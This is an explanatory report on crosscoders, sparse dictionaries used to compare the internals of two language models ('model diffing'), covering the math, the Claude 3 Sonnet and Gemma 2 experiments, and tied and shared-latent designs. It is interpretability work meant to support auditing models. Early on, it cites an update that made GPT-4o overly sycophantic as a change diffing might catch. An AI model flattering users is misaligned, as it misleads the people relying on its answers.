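# Crosscoder designs for comparing two neural networks

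## How one dictionary can describe two networks

A crosscoder is a tool for comparing the internal computations of neural networks. Researchers run the same text through two or more networks, record the numbers each network computes, and fit a single dictionary of recurring patterns to all the recordings. Each entry has a separate part for each network, so an analyst can check whether the entry helps account for the numbers from one network or from all of them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), and used it both to follow a pattern through the layers of one network and to compare networks.

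Researchers call such comparisons "model diffing", after the software tools that list the changed lines between two versions of a program. They usually compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a fine-tuned version that developers trained further, for example to hold a conversation. Ordinary tests of behaviour can only catch differences that somebody thought to test for. For example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model overly sycophantic. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that comparing the two versions' internals might have flagged the change before release.

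Much earlier work compared whole representations, either by computing an overall similarity score or by testing whether one network still worked when it received another's internal states through a translation layer. A crosscoder instead produces a list of separate dictionary entries to inspect. Crosscoder designs differ mainly in which entries each network can use and in how training keeps the number of active entries small.

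### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. Crosscoder experiments usually take activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. The vector's length is the model's width. In one pair that Jiralerspong and Bricken compared, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has a width of 4,096 and GPT-OSS-20B has a width of 2,880.

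A single one of those numbers seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept instead corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the activation extends further along that direction when the concept is more strongly present. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept, where each weight is how strongly that concept is present. The network can compute those weights from the text in an arbitrarily complicated way, since only the step from weights to activation has to be linear.

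A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model plausibly represents far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and a large space holds a great many of these. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a very small network that had to pass five synthetic concepts through two dimensions and recover them. When the concepts were present all the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was mostly absent, the network stored additional ones at oblique angles. An active concept then produces small false signals for its neighbours, but rarely active concepts are seldom active together, and the network's output stage can filter out small false signals. The experiment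 shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of the detail carries over to real networks.

If the hypothesis holds for language models, no choice of axes will separate the concepts, because there are more concepts than axes. An analyst then needs a dictionary with more directions than the space has dimensions, and a rule that only a few directions may be active on any one token.

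### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary for a single model. It is a small separate network that compresses nothing: it expands an activation x of d numbers into a much longer list of m numbers, almost all zero, and then rebuilds x from the list. The encoder computes the list, and the decoder does the rebuilding:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list f is the sparse code, and each of its m positions is a latent. Latent i has an activation strength fᵢ on the current token and a decoder vector vᵢ, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The vectors eᵢ and the offsets bᵢ and c are also learned. Many papers call latents "features", but this report uses a separate word because a latent is a product of training and may or may not match a concept that the model represents.

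In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. One latent in the largest autoencoder responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and according to Anthropic's summary of the work, discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek also activate it.

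Training has to reward accurate reconstruction and few active latents at the same time. The older way to do this is an L1 penalty, which charges for the total size of the latent activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖vᵢ‖

The double bars denote a vector's length, and λ sets how heavily sparsity is weighted relative to accuracy. The penalty uses total size instead of the number of active latents because a count provides no useful gradient for training. Without the factor ‖vᵢ‖, training could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would lower the penalty but leave the reconstruction unchanged. L1 also shrinks the activations of latents that should be strongly active, which makes the reconstruction less accurate.

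Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) proposed BatchTopK in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. In a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. Each token has k active latents on average, but a token with more to encode can have more. On the small language model GPT-2, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-level selection, so the code for one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

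Two measures of a dictionary's quality are the fraction of variance it explains and the share of its latents that are dead. The fraction of variance explained is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the original activations, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Templeton and colleagues reached at least 0.65 with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. Dead latents never activate over a long stretch of text, in their case 10 million tokens. They made up roughly 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, leaving about 12 million of its 34 million latents working.

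Steering tests whether a latent's direction influences what the model writes, whereas a list of the texts on which the latent is most active can only show a correlation. The experimenter adds a multiple of the latent's decoder vector to the model's activations while the model generates text, and looks for a change in the output. Jiralerspong and Bricken scale the added vector so that a strength of 1 equals the latent's highest activation in the training data.

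### One code, two decoders

A crosscoder matches latents between two models as part of training. The alternative is to train a separate autoencoder on each model and match the latents afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues considered this approach for the layers of a single model and expected it to be difficult, because the latents a training run finds depend partly on chance. The same difficulty arises between models.

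Take model A with width d_A and model B with width d_B. Both process the same text, and at a given token they hold the activations xᴬ and xᴮ. The crosscoder computes one code from the pair and two reconstructions from the code:

f = σ(Eᴬxᴬ + Eᴮxᴮ + b)

x̂ᴬ = Dᴬf + cᴬ

x̂ᴮ = Dᴮf + cᴮ

The encoder Eᴬ is an m × d_A matrix and Eᴮ is an m × d_B matrix. Both products therefore have m entries, so the crosscoder can add them even when the two models differ in width. The function σ, which is ReLU or BatchTopK, turns the sum into a single sparse code f with one activation strength per latent. The decoder Dᴬ is a d_A × m matrix whose i-th column is vᵢᴬ, the decoder vector of latent i in model A. Likewise, Dᴮ is a d_B × m matrix with columns vᵢᴮ. Lindsey and colleagues add the two encoder contributions, while Jiralerspong and Bricken average them. Averaging halves both terms, but larger encoder weights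 can compensate.

With an L1 penalty, the training loss adds up the errors of both models and charges each latent for both of its decoder vectors:

loss = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖vᵢᴬ‖ + ‖vᵢᴮ‖)

Adding the two lengths separately, rather than treating the pair as one long vector, encourages latents that serve a single model. The last term disappears under BatchTopK. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, write the equations for any number of models, with one encoder and one decoder for each.

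Lindsey and colleagues call this basic version "acausal". Every latent reads from and writes to every compared site. A site can be a layer or a whole model. The name makes sense for layers, because an early layer influences later ones and never the reverse. A causal variant follows that order, for instance by letting a latent read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones. Two separate models do not feed into each other, so the acausal form is the natural one for comparing them. The standard crosscoder is an acausal crosscoder with no latents reserved for a particular use.

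Because the two models share a single code, a latent counts as the same in both if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction is entirely different in each. Models of different widths could not be compared otherwise, since a direction in 4,096 dimensions cannot equal one in 2,880. However, as Yu and colleagues point out, the joint code does not show which model made a latent fire. When a latent has an activation of 2 on some token, model A may have contributed all of it or half of it.

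### Relative decoder norm and cosine similarity

The evidence about who uses a latent therefore has to come mainly from the decoder vectors. Their lengths give the relative decoder norm:

Rᵢ = ‖vᵢᴬ‖ / (‖vᵢᴬ‖ + ‖vᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 means that the latent adds about equally to both reconstructions, which suggests that it is shared. A latent with a value near 1 adds almost nothing to model B's reconstruction, and one with a value near 0 adds almost nothing to model A's. Either value suggests that the latent is exclusive to one model. Some papers put the other model in the numerator, which reverses the scale.

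Their directions give the decoder cosine similarity, which ignores length:

cosᵢ = (vᵢᴬ · vᵢᴮ) / (‖vᵢᴬ‖ ‖vᵢᴮ‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here are three invented latents in two models of width 2.

| Latent | Vector in A | Vector in B | Lengths | Relative norm | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
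| Rotated | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| Nearly exclusive | (4, 3) | (0, 0.2) | 5 and 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.6 |

Suppose that on some token the shared latent has an activation of 2, the nearly exclusive latent 1 and the rotated latent 0, and that the offsets are zero. The reconstruction for model A is 2 × (3, 4) + (4, 3) = (10, 11), and for model B it is 2 × (3, 4) + (0, 0.2) = (6, 8.2). Both reconstructions use the same code, but the nearly exclusive latent affects almost only A's.

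The relative norm alone would not distinguish the rotated latent from the shared one, but the rotated latent's cosine of 0.6 shows that the two models store the content in different directions. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues interpret this pattern in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* as the same feature being used differently. The nearly exclusive latent also has a cosine of 0.6, but this means little because one model's vector hardly contributes. The cosine is useful only for latents that both models use, so the relative norm should be checked first.

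The cutoff for calling a latent "exclusive" is a convention. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set the cutoffs at 0.95 and 0.05, while Jiralerspong and Bricken use 0.8 and 0.2 in their synthetic tests. In a standard crosscoder, a decoder vector's length is almost never exactly zero, though designs with reserved latents can force it to be. For models of unequal width, Yu and colleagues measure length as the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, divided by the square root of the width. With M models, an evenly shared latent then scores 1/M for each.

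### A different representation need not mean different knowledge

Relative norm and cosine similarity both describe how a model stores something, and storage can change while behaviour stays the same. Elhage and colleagues multiply a network's word vectors by an invertible matrix and the weights that read them by its inverse, which can change the network's directions but leaves its output the same on every input. The cosine between matching decoder vectors in the old and new networks could then be low, even though the networks behave identically. If the matrix only doubled every number, the relative norm of a perfectly shared latent would move from 0.5 to 0.67 or 0.33, depending on which network is A. Rescaling both models' activations before training, as is usual, removes this distortion but does not undo a rotation. Cosine similarity is therefore most informative for a base model and its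 fine-tuned version, which start from the same weights, and tells us little about two independently trained models, even if their widths match.

Behaviour can also change while the dictionary stays nearly the same. Yu and colleagues studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. The trained student dominated no latents in any of their three comparisons, and its shares of the decoder norms matched those of the student before training. With one of the teachers, however, a latent that responds to the word "Wait" in the student's reasoning became active 35% less often, a change that the decoder vectors barely reflected.

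The label "exclusive" needs the same care. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent for alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party that was exclusive to the Chinese model Qwen3-8B. They claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for this content, with no direct linear counterpart in the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They do not infer that Llama has no information about those positions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to show that latents reflect real differences in how two models process information rather than more superficial differences in representation. A relative norm of 0.96 is a reason to steer both models with the latent and compare their outputs.

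## Reading both models at once: Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a standard crosscoder with one million latents on the middle-layer residual streams of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They wanted to know whether the dictionary would separate content that both models share from content that fine-tuning had added or removed.

The relative decoder norms of the latents formed three distinct clusters: latents shared by both models, latents exclusive to Claude 3 Sonnet, and latents exclusive to its base model. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, which together made up about 1% of the dictionary. This is consistent with earlier studies, which suggested that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes to a mostly unchanged network. But the percentage is a poor guide to how much the changes matter, since a single latent could have a large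 effect on behaviour.

Lindsey and colleagues then compared each shared latent's two decoder vectors. Almost all pairs were closely aligned, which they took as a sign that the latent represents the same concept and does the same job in both models. For a few thousand latents, the similarity was very low or negative. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way in these cases, but they did not investigate further. This group is roughly as large as either set of exclusive latents, so an analyst who inspects only exclusive latents may miss a comparable number of candidate differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later studied such latents in smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and found that they tend to be active in specific contexts, often on a single token.

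Some of the exclusive latents made sense. Several on the base model's side responded to human-assistant conversations that Claude's training would discourage, and one responded to dialogues with a smartphone assistant. However, Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. They had more success when they started from a token of interest and looked at which latents were active on it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the decoder norms form clusters, but much weaker evidence about what fine-tuning taught the model.

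### Why the penalty adds two decoder lengths

The clusters depend on the L1 penalty's use of the sum of the two decoder lengths. A more obvious choice would be to join the two decoder vectors end to end and take the length of the result:

sum: f (‖vᴬ‖ + ‖vᴮ‖)

joint length: f √(‖vᴬ‖² + ‖vᴮ‖²)

An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' activations, stacked into one long vector, would use the joint length. Suppose both models represent a concept with strength 1. The dictionary can describe it with one shared latent or with two exclusive latents active together. Both options give the same reconstructions, so only the penalty can favor one over the other. The table shows the penalty for each option with activations of 1. It also includes two latents that mainly help reconstruct model A's activations.

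| Latents | Lengths in A and B | Sum | Joint length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Two exclusive | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One nearly exclusive | (1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| One fully exclusive | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

When the penalty uses the sum of the decoder lengths, splitting a shared latent into two exclusive copies with the same activation changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) proves this for decoder vectors of any length. When the penalty uses the joint length instead, and each decoder vector has length 1, the penalty per unit of activation is 1.41 for the shared latent and 2 for the pair, which encourages merging them during training.

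The lower half of the table shows why Lindsey and colleagues still chose the sum. When the decoder vector in model A has length 1, a small leftover vector of length 0.1 in model B adds 0.1 to the sum but only 0.005 to the joint length. If the length in B is y, the slope of the sum with respect to y is always 1, while the slope of the joint length is y/√(1 + y²), which approaches zero as y does. Penalizing the sum therefore keeps shrinking an unneeded decoder vector towards zero, whereas penalizing the joint length has little effect once the vector is short. According to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, crosscoders that use the joint length do not produce exclusive latents.

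Lindsey and colleagues also wanted to compare a crosscoder's loss with the total loss of separate autoencoders. The joint length would give the crosscoder an unfair advantage, because it could lower its penalty by spreading a latent over several layers or models. They acknowledge that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active latents, so it may suit applications that don't require finding exclusive content.

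The summed penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones, so it allows exclusive latents but does not favour a single latent for a concept that both models have. Sharing is favoured mainly because the dictionary is limited in size, and a shared latent takes up one entry where an exclusive pair takes up two. The penalty also steadily pushes each model's contribution towards zero, which can remove one that is weak but real. Minder and colleagues later found many falsely exclusive latents in crosscoders with this penalty. A clean gap between the clusters is therefore partly a product of the loss.

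### An open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small model whose weights Google has published, and its instruction-tuned chat version. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the residual stream entering layer 14, about halfway through the network. They used 400 million tokens of training text, half from the Pile, a large general text collection, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of conversations between people and chatbots.

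The three clusters appeared again, and most shared latents still had closely aligned decoder vectors, though some had low or negative cosine similarity. But Kissane and colleagues counted more latents exclusive to the chat model (about 225, or 1.4% of the dictionary) than to the base model (about 60, or 0.4%). They did not know whether this imbalance reflects something about Gemma or is an artefact of their training setup.

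An average of 81 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained about 78% of the variance in each model. When Kissane and colleagues replaced each model's activations with the reconstruction, its next-token prediction worsened about 5% as much as when they set the activations to zero. They considered the crosscoder good enough for research, with substantial room for improvement. If a difference between the models lies in the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, no latent will represent it.

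The individual latents resembled Anthropic's. One base-exclusive latent seemed to be active when an assistant begins to respond to an instruction, and one chat-exclusive latent at the end of an instruction, often just before the response starts. Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have to delete and replace the base model's outdated representations of such conversations. But the two latents are active at nearly the same point in a dialogue, so they could also be two versions of one concept. A shared latent for the end of an acronym in parentheses was easier to label because it raised the probability of a closing parenthesis in both models. Like Lindsey and colleagues, Kissane's team examined only a handful of latents and chose the most interesting ones.

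Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined the mismatch in the counts because the two models in their own comparisons consistently had almost the same number of exclusive latents. They trained crosscoders on synthetic activations for two models with a known number of shared and exclusive concepts. The number of exclusive latents for each model followed the true proportions, so the method does not force the counts to be equal. They also trained a crosscoder on real models using text without chat transcripts, which removed about 20% of the exclusive latents but left the counts as even as before. They concluded that something particular to their models or training setup probably causes the symmetry. Until the cause is known, 225 against 60 is weak evidence that fine-tuning added more concepts to Gemma than it removed.

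### One activation for two models

The encoder may explain the symmetry. It produces one code for both models, so a latent cannot be active in one and inactive in the other on the same token. But fine-tuning may well keep a concept and change when the model uses it. For instance, a base model might represent refusal when it reads about a character declining a favour, while the chat model might represent it both then and when a user asks for something harmful.

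As an invented example, suppose both models represent such a concept along a direction of length 1, and its strength is always 0 or 1. The concept is present in both models on 60 tokens, only in model A on another 20, and only in model B on another 20.

A single shared latent cannot reconstruct all 100 tokens accurately. On the 40 tokens where the models disagree, its best activation is 0.5, which omits half of the concept from one model's reconstruction and wrongly adds half to the other's. The squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 per token, or 20 in total. An accurate and readable solution would use three latents: a shared one for the 60 common tokens and an exclusive one for each set of 20. But two exclusive latents would be just as accurate, with one active on the 80 tokens where A has the concept and the other on the 80 where B has it.

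| Solution | Squared error | Sum of lengths | Joint length | Latent activations counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 20 | 160 | 113 | 100 |
| One shared and two exclusive latents | 0 | 160 | 125 | 100 |
| Two exclusive latents | 0 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

The sum of lengths is 160 in every case. The error rules out the single shared latent if the dictionary has room for an alternative, but the L1 loss does not distinguish between the other two solutions. The pair of exclusive latents has an advantage because it needs two dictionary entries instead of three. An analyst who found this pair would see a latent labelled as exclusive to A, although B represents the same concept on 60 of the 80 tokens where the latent is active. Minder and colleagues derived this failure in general form. They also point out that BatchTopK discourages the exclusive pair because it limits the number of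 active latents, and the pair needs 160 activations instead of 100.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced the same pattern in synthetic data. They drew all concepts from a common pool and varied the probability that a concept would be active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented concepts that were rarely active in both at once as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for the two models. In their comparisons of real models, the exclusive latents they could interpret also looked similar in both models and were active in similar contexts. They consider it plausible that differences in timing or context explain at least part of the symmetry. If so, many pairs of exclusive latents in the Claude comparison represent concepts that both models have but use on different occasions.

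An analyst can observe such a change more directly with an autoencoder trained on the base model alone. The analyst runs it on each model's activations for the same text and looks for latents that are active in only one model. According to Lindsey and colleagues, this shows how the fine-tuned model uses existing abstractions in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder describes the difference through abstractions specific to one model. However, the base model's autoencoder has no latents for directions that fine-tuning created. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the crosscoder is the better choice when fine-tuning used more computation relative to the original training.

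Joint reading also requires researchers to run both models whenever they compute the code. Suppose a latent has an offset of −1.5 and, on some token, receives 1.2 from model A's encoder and 1.0 from model B's. Its activation is 0.7 with both models, but with model A alone the sum is −0.3, so the latent appears inactive. Developers who wanted to monitor a deployed chat model with a crosscoder would therefore also need to run the base model on every conversation.

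The text must also suit both models. Kissane and colleagues marked the speakers with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" instead of using Gemma's official chat format, whose special control tokens often broke the base model. They suspected that some chat-specific latents are most active on those tokens, so their crosscoder may have missed content that appears when people use the chat model normally. If they had given each model its own format, the two activations would no longer have come from identical text.

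### Encoders that read from one site

A crosscoder does not have to read from every site that it reconstructs. Lindsey and colleagues built one with a restricted encoder to study a single MLP layer. An MLP layer, short for multilayer perceptron, is a part of a language model that takes in the residual stream, transforms it token by token and adds the result back. Their crosscoder reads only the residual stream before the layer, but reconstructs both that state and the layer's output:

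f = σ(Eᵖʳᵉ xᵖʳᵉ + b)

x̂ᵖʳᵉ = Dᵖʳᵉ f + cᵖʳᵉ

x̂ᵒᵘᵗ = Dᵒᵘᵗ f + cᵒᵘᵗ

The relative decoder norms formed three clusters here too. Some latents contributed only to the input state, some to both, and some only to the output. Lindsey and colleagues interpret the last group as content that the MLP layer newly computed.

The restricted encoder makes it possible to ask where that new content came from. All information about a latent's activation has to pass through the state before the layer, which the dictionary has already broken down into latents. The contribution of an earlier latent j to a new latent i is therefore

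contribution of j to i = fⱼ (eᵢ · vⱼᵖʳᵉ)

where eᵢ is the encoder vector of latent i. One latent in the output was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Each of its strongest inputs responded to one particular word of this kind in particular contexts. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same arrangement, in which an abstract latent draws on specific instances, but they describe the evidence as anecdotal. With a joint encoder, such a latent could also be active because the encoder had read the MLP layer's output, and the calculation would not account for its full activation.

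For latents with relative norms between 0.3 and 0.7, the directions of the vectors before and after the layer were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was weak and varied widely. The layer apparently passes on much of its content in a different direction. Two neighbouring sites in a single network can therefore represent the same concept with vectors that have low cosine similarity.

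Lindsey and colleagues also tested a causal crosscoder on the layers of one model, restricting the encoder so that each latent reads from a single layer. This design did slightly better than a crosscoder that reads from all layers when both used the same amount of training computation, but worse by a factor of three to four when both had the same dictionary size.

The same idea could apply to two models. An encoder that read only the base model would need only that model to compute the code, and every latent in the chat model could be explained in terms of the base model's activations. But the crosscoder could capture what fine-tuning added only as far as those activations predict it, and anything they don't predict would get no latent. The joint encoder avoids this limitation, but a latent's activation doesn't show which model caused it.

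### Tied crosscoders: one concept with separate activations

Santiago Aranguri's *Tied Crosscoder* (2025) proposed a design that keeps the joint encoder but lets a concept be active at different times in the two models. Aranguri first tested whether a change in timing produces duplicate latents. He fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on 1,000 passages that stop just before the word "blue" and 1,000 that stop just before "green". The first copy learned to supply the correct colour, while the second learned to supply the wrong colour for half of the passages, which strengthened its association between the two colours.

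A standard crosscoder trained on the two copies contained an exclusive latent for each. Both latents had "blue" and "green" among the three tokens whose probability they raised most, and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, so almost the same direction appeared as exclusive to each copy. A crosscoder comparing the second copy with the original Gemma also had an exclusive latent for the fine-tuned copy, but the closest match to that latent was a shared one, with a cosine similarity of 0.91. A change in how concepts go together can therefore produce matching exclusive latents, but does not always do so.

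The tied crosscoder arranges its latents in groups of three. Each group has a shared latent with activation sᵢ, a base latent with activation aᵢ and a chat latent with activation bᵢ. If A is the base model and B the chat model, the reconstructions are, leaving out the constant offsets,

x̂ᴬ = Σᵢ (sᵢ + aᵢ) vᵢᴬ

x̂ᴮ = Σᵢ (sᵢ + bᵢ) vᵢᴮ

The decoder vectors are tied: the shared and base latents in a group use the same vector in the base model, and the shared and chat latents use the same vector in the chat model. These two vectors, vᵢᴬ and vᵢᴮ, are separate, so a concept can have different directions in the two models. Each latent has its own encoder, so the three activations can differ on any token. Using the tied crosscoder requires running both models because all three encoders take input from both.

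What holds a group together is the shared latent. If it is often active, the two decoder vectors have to describe content that occurs in both models at the same time, and they come to represent roughly the same concept. If it is never active, nothing connects the base latent to the chat latent. Aranguri therefore had to make the shared latent the cheaper option, and changed the penalty to

λ Σᵢ [sᵢ (‖vᵢᴬ‖ + ‖vᵢᴮ‖) + η (aᵢ ‖vᵢᴬ‖ + bᵢ ‖vᵢᴮ‖)]

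With η = 1, using the shared latent adds as much to the penalty as using the other two together, which is the same weakness as in the standard crosscoder. Aranguri set η to 2. In the example with 100 tokens, the penalty is then 120 + 2 × 40 = 200 for a group that uses its shared latent on the 60 common tokens, and 2 × 160 = 320 for a group that uses only its base and chat latents. Both reconstruct the concept perfectly, but the penalty is now lower for the solution that shows where the models agree.

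Aranguri trained 16,384 of these groups on layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 250 million tokens from the Pile and LMSYS-Chat-1M and a modified version of Kissane and colleagues' code. For each group, he counted how often each of the three latents was active. The ratio of chat activations to shared activations measures how much the chat model has extended the use of a concept, which a decoder norm cannot do.

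In one group with a chat-to-shared ratio of about 0.2, the chat latent was most active where an assistant declined a user's request. On general text from the Pile, the base latent was most active on refusals in question-and-answer passages and replies to requests. In a second group, the chat latent again responded to an assistant's refusals, but the base latent responded to legal and medical disclaimers. Aranguri concludes that the chat model's refusals bring together several kinds of refusal that the base model already represented. As a comparison, he took interpretable chat-exclusive latents from a standard crosscoder and looked up the base model's decoder vectors with the most similar directions, but he could not interpret the results.

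The evidence for this account of refusal is suggestive at best. Aranguri took the strongest examples for the chat latents from chatbot conversations and those for the base latents from the Pile, so some of the contrast between the latents may come from the difference in texts. He did not steer either model to check that the base latent's direction contributes to refusals. The tied crosscoder also has three times as many encoder weights as a standard one with 16,384 latents, which gives it twice as many parameters overall. Part of any gain in clarity could come from this larger size.

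A separate measurement gives some support to the idea that fine-tuning changes which concepts occur together. Aranguri used existing sparse autoencoders for the larger Gemma 2 9B and its chat version. For each model, he listed the latents that were more active on prompts likely to lead to "I cannot" than on those likely to lead to "Yes", and the latents that were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The latents on both lists made up about 19% of all listed latents in the base model and 39% in the chat model. But each model had its own autoencoder, so differences between the autoencoders may account for part of the increase.

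In the trained tied crosscoder, Aranguri found no chat latent for an entirely new concept. For every chat latent, the shared latent in its group was active on even more tokens. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly puts existing concepts to new uses. But with η = 2 the penalty also favors grouping loosely related content together, and Aranguri tried no other value. He expects that a smaller η might reveal concepts that exist only in the chat model.

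## Latents reserved for what the models share: a sleeper agent, and a dense and a mixture-of-experts model

Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents in their Claude 3 Sonnet comparison. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a likely reason in 2025, when they compared a base model with a helpful-only version of it, fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Both models resembled Claude 3 Sonnet but were smaller. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. Some had a clear meaning, but many were active in seemingly unrelated contexts.

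A latent's density is the share of tokens on which it is active, and a polysemantic latent is one with several unrelated meanings. Polysemantic latents are of little use for comparing models. If one is active on tool calls, legal notices and cooking recipes, an analyst cannot tell which of the three fine-tuning changed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed an explanation for them and a new design that reserves some latents for shared content. They present the work as preliminary.

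### Competition for dictionary entries

Their explanation starts from the limited size of the dictionary. A shared latent adds to the penalty for two decoder vectors but reduces the error in two reconstructions. Both the added penalty and the error reduction are twice those of a similar exclusive latent, so the net benefit is also twice as large.

Suppose a latent lowers the squared error by 1.0 on each active token for every model it helps to reconstruct, and adds 0.4 to the penalty for each of those models. A shared latent then lowers the loss by 2 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 1.2 per active token, and an exclusive latent lowers it by 0.6. If each is active on 1,000 tokens, the total reductions are 1,200 and 600. If only one dictionary entry is left, the loss is therefore lower when that entry is used for the shared concept. An exclusive latent would have to be active on 2,000 tokens to lower the loss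 by the same amount.

This could raise the density of exclusive latents in two ways. Common exclusive concepts could get latents while rare ones get none, or a single latent could cover several exclusive concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues emphasise the combined latents, which would also account for the unrelated contexts. Even before counting the penalty, a combined latent removes more error than a latent for one concept, but only if the concepts' directions overlap. Suppose two concepts of length 1 exist only in model A, each present on 1,000 tokens and never together. A latent for one of them removes a squared error of 1 on each of its 1,000 tokens, or 1,000 in total. If the two directions are perpendicular, a latent halfway between them removes 0.5 on each of 2,000 tokens, which is also 1,000. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, the halfway latent removes 0.8 on each token, or 1,600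 in total.

The arithmetic also explains only a twofold difference in density, whereas exclusive latents were measured to be about ten times as dense as shared ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken later found another sign of the same bias in synthetic data, where every crosscoder design they tested learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones.

### Synthetic tests with ample and scarce latents

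Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the explanation by again using synthetic activations, where they could set the true number of shared and exclusive concepts. Crosscoders trained on these activations reproduced the three clusters of relative decoder norms and the spread of cosine similarities seen in real models. Rotating the shared concepts further between the two models lowered the cosine similarities, which supports the view that a latent with a low cosine similarity can represent a concept that both models have but encode in different directions.

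They then compared a dictionary that was much larger than the number of concepts with one that was only somewhat larger.

| | Ample dictionary | Scarce dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | 300 | 500 |
| Exclusive concepts per model | 75 | 100 |
| Total concepts | 450 | 700 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per concept | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Density of exclusive latents | Similar to shared latents | Higher than shared latents |

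For the ample dictionary, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues list 300 shared and 75 exclusive concepts and give a total of 450. That total is correct only if each model has 75 exclusive concepts (300 + 75 + 75).

The contrast fits the explanation, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe that real crosscoders are in the scarce regime, because even Anthropic's largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents. But the two tests differed in both the number of concepts and the size of the dictionary. Even the scarce dictionary had more latents than concepts, so a perfect training run could have given every concept its own latent. Concepts must therefore start competing for latents before the latents run out, perhaps because training leaves some unused or duplicates others.

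### A cheaper set of shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues responded by making some of the shared latents cheaper. They divide the dictionary into a small set S of designated shared latents and a large set F of ordinary ones, and train with the loss

loss = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ_S Σ_{i in S} fᵢ ‖vᵢ‖ + λ_F Σ_{i in F} fᵢ (‖vᵢᴬ‖ + ‖vᵢᴮ‖)

Each latent in S has one decoder vector vᵢ, which it adds to both reconstructions. Latents in F keep separate vectors and can still become shared or exclusive during training. The weight λ_S is 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_F, and the loss counts one decoder vector for a latent in S but two for a latent in F. For a concept of length 1 in both models, a shared latent in F with an activation of 1 therefore adds 2λ_F to the loss, while a latent in S with the same activation adds 0.1λ_F to 0.2λ_F, or 5% to 10% as much.

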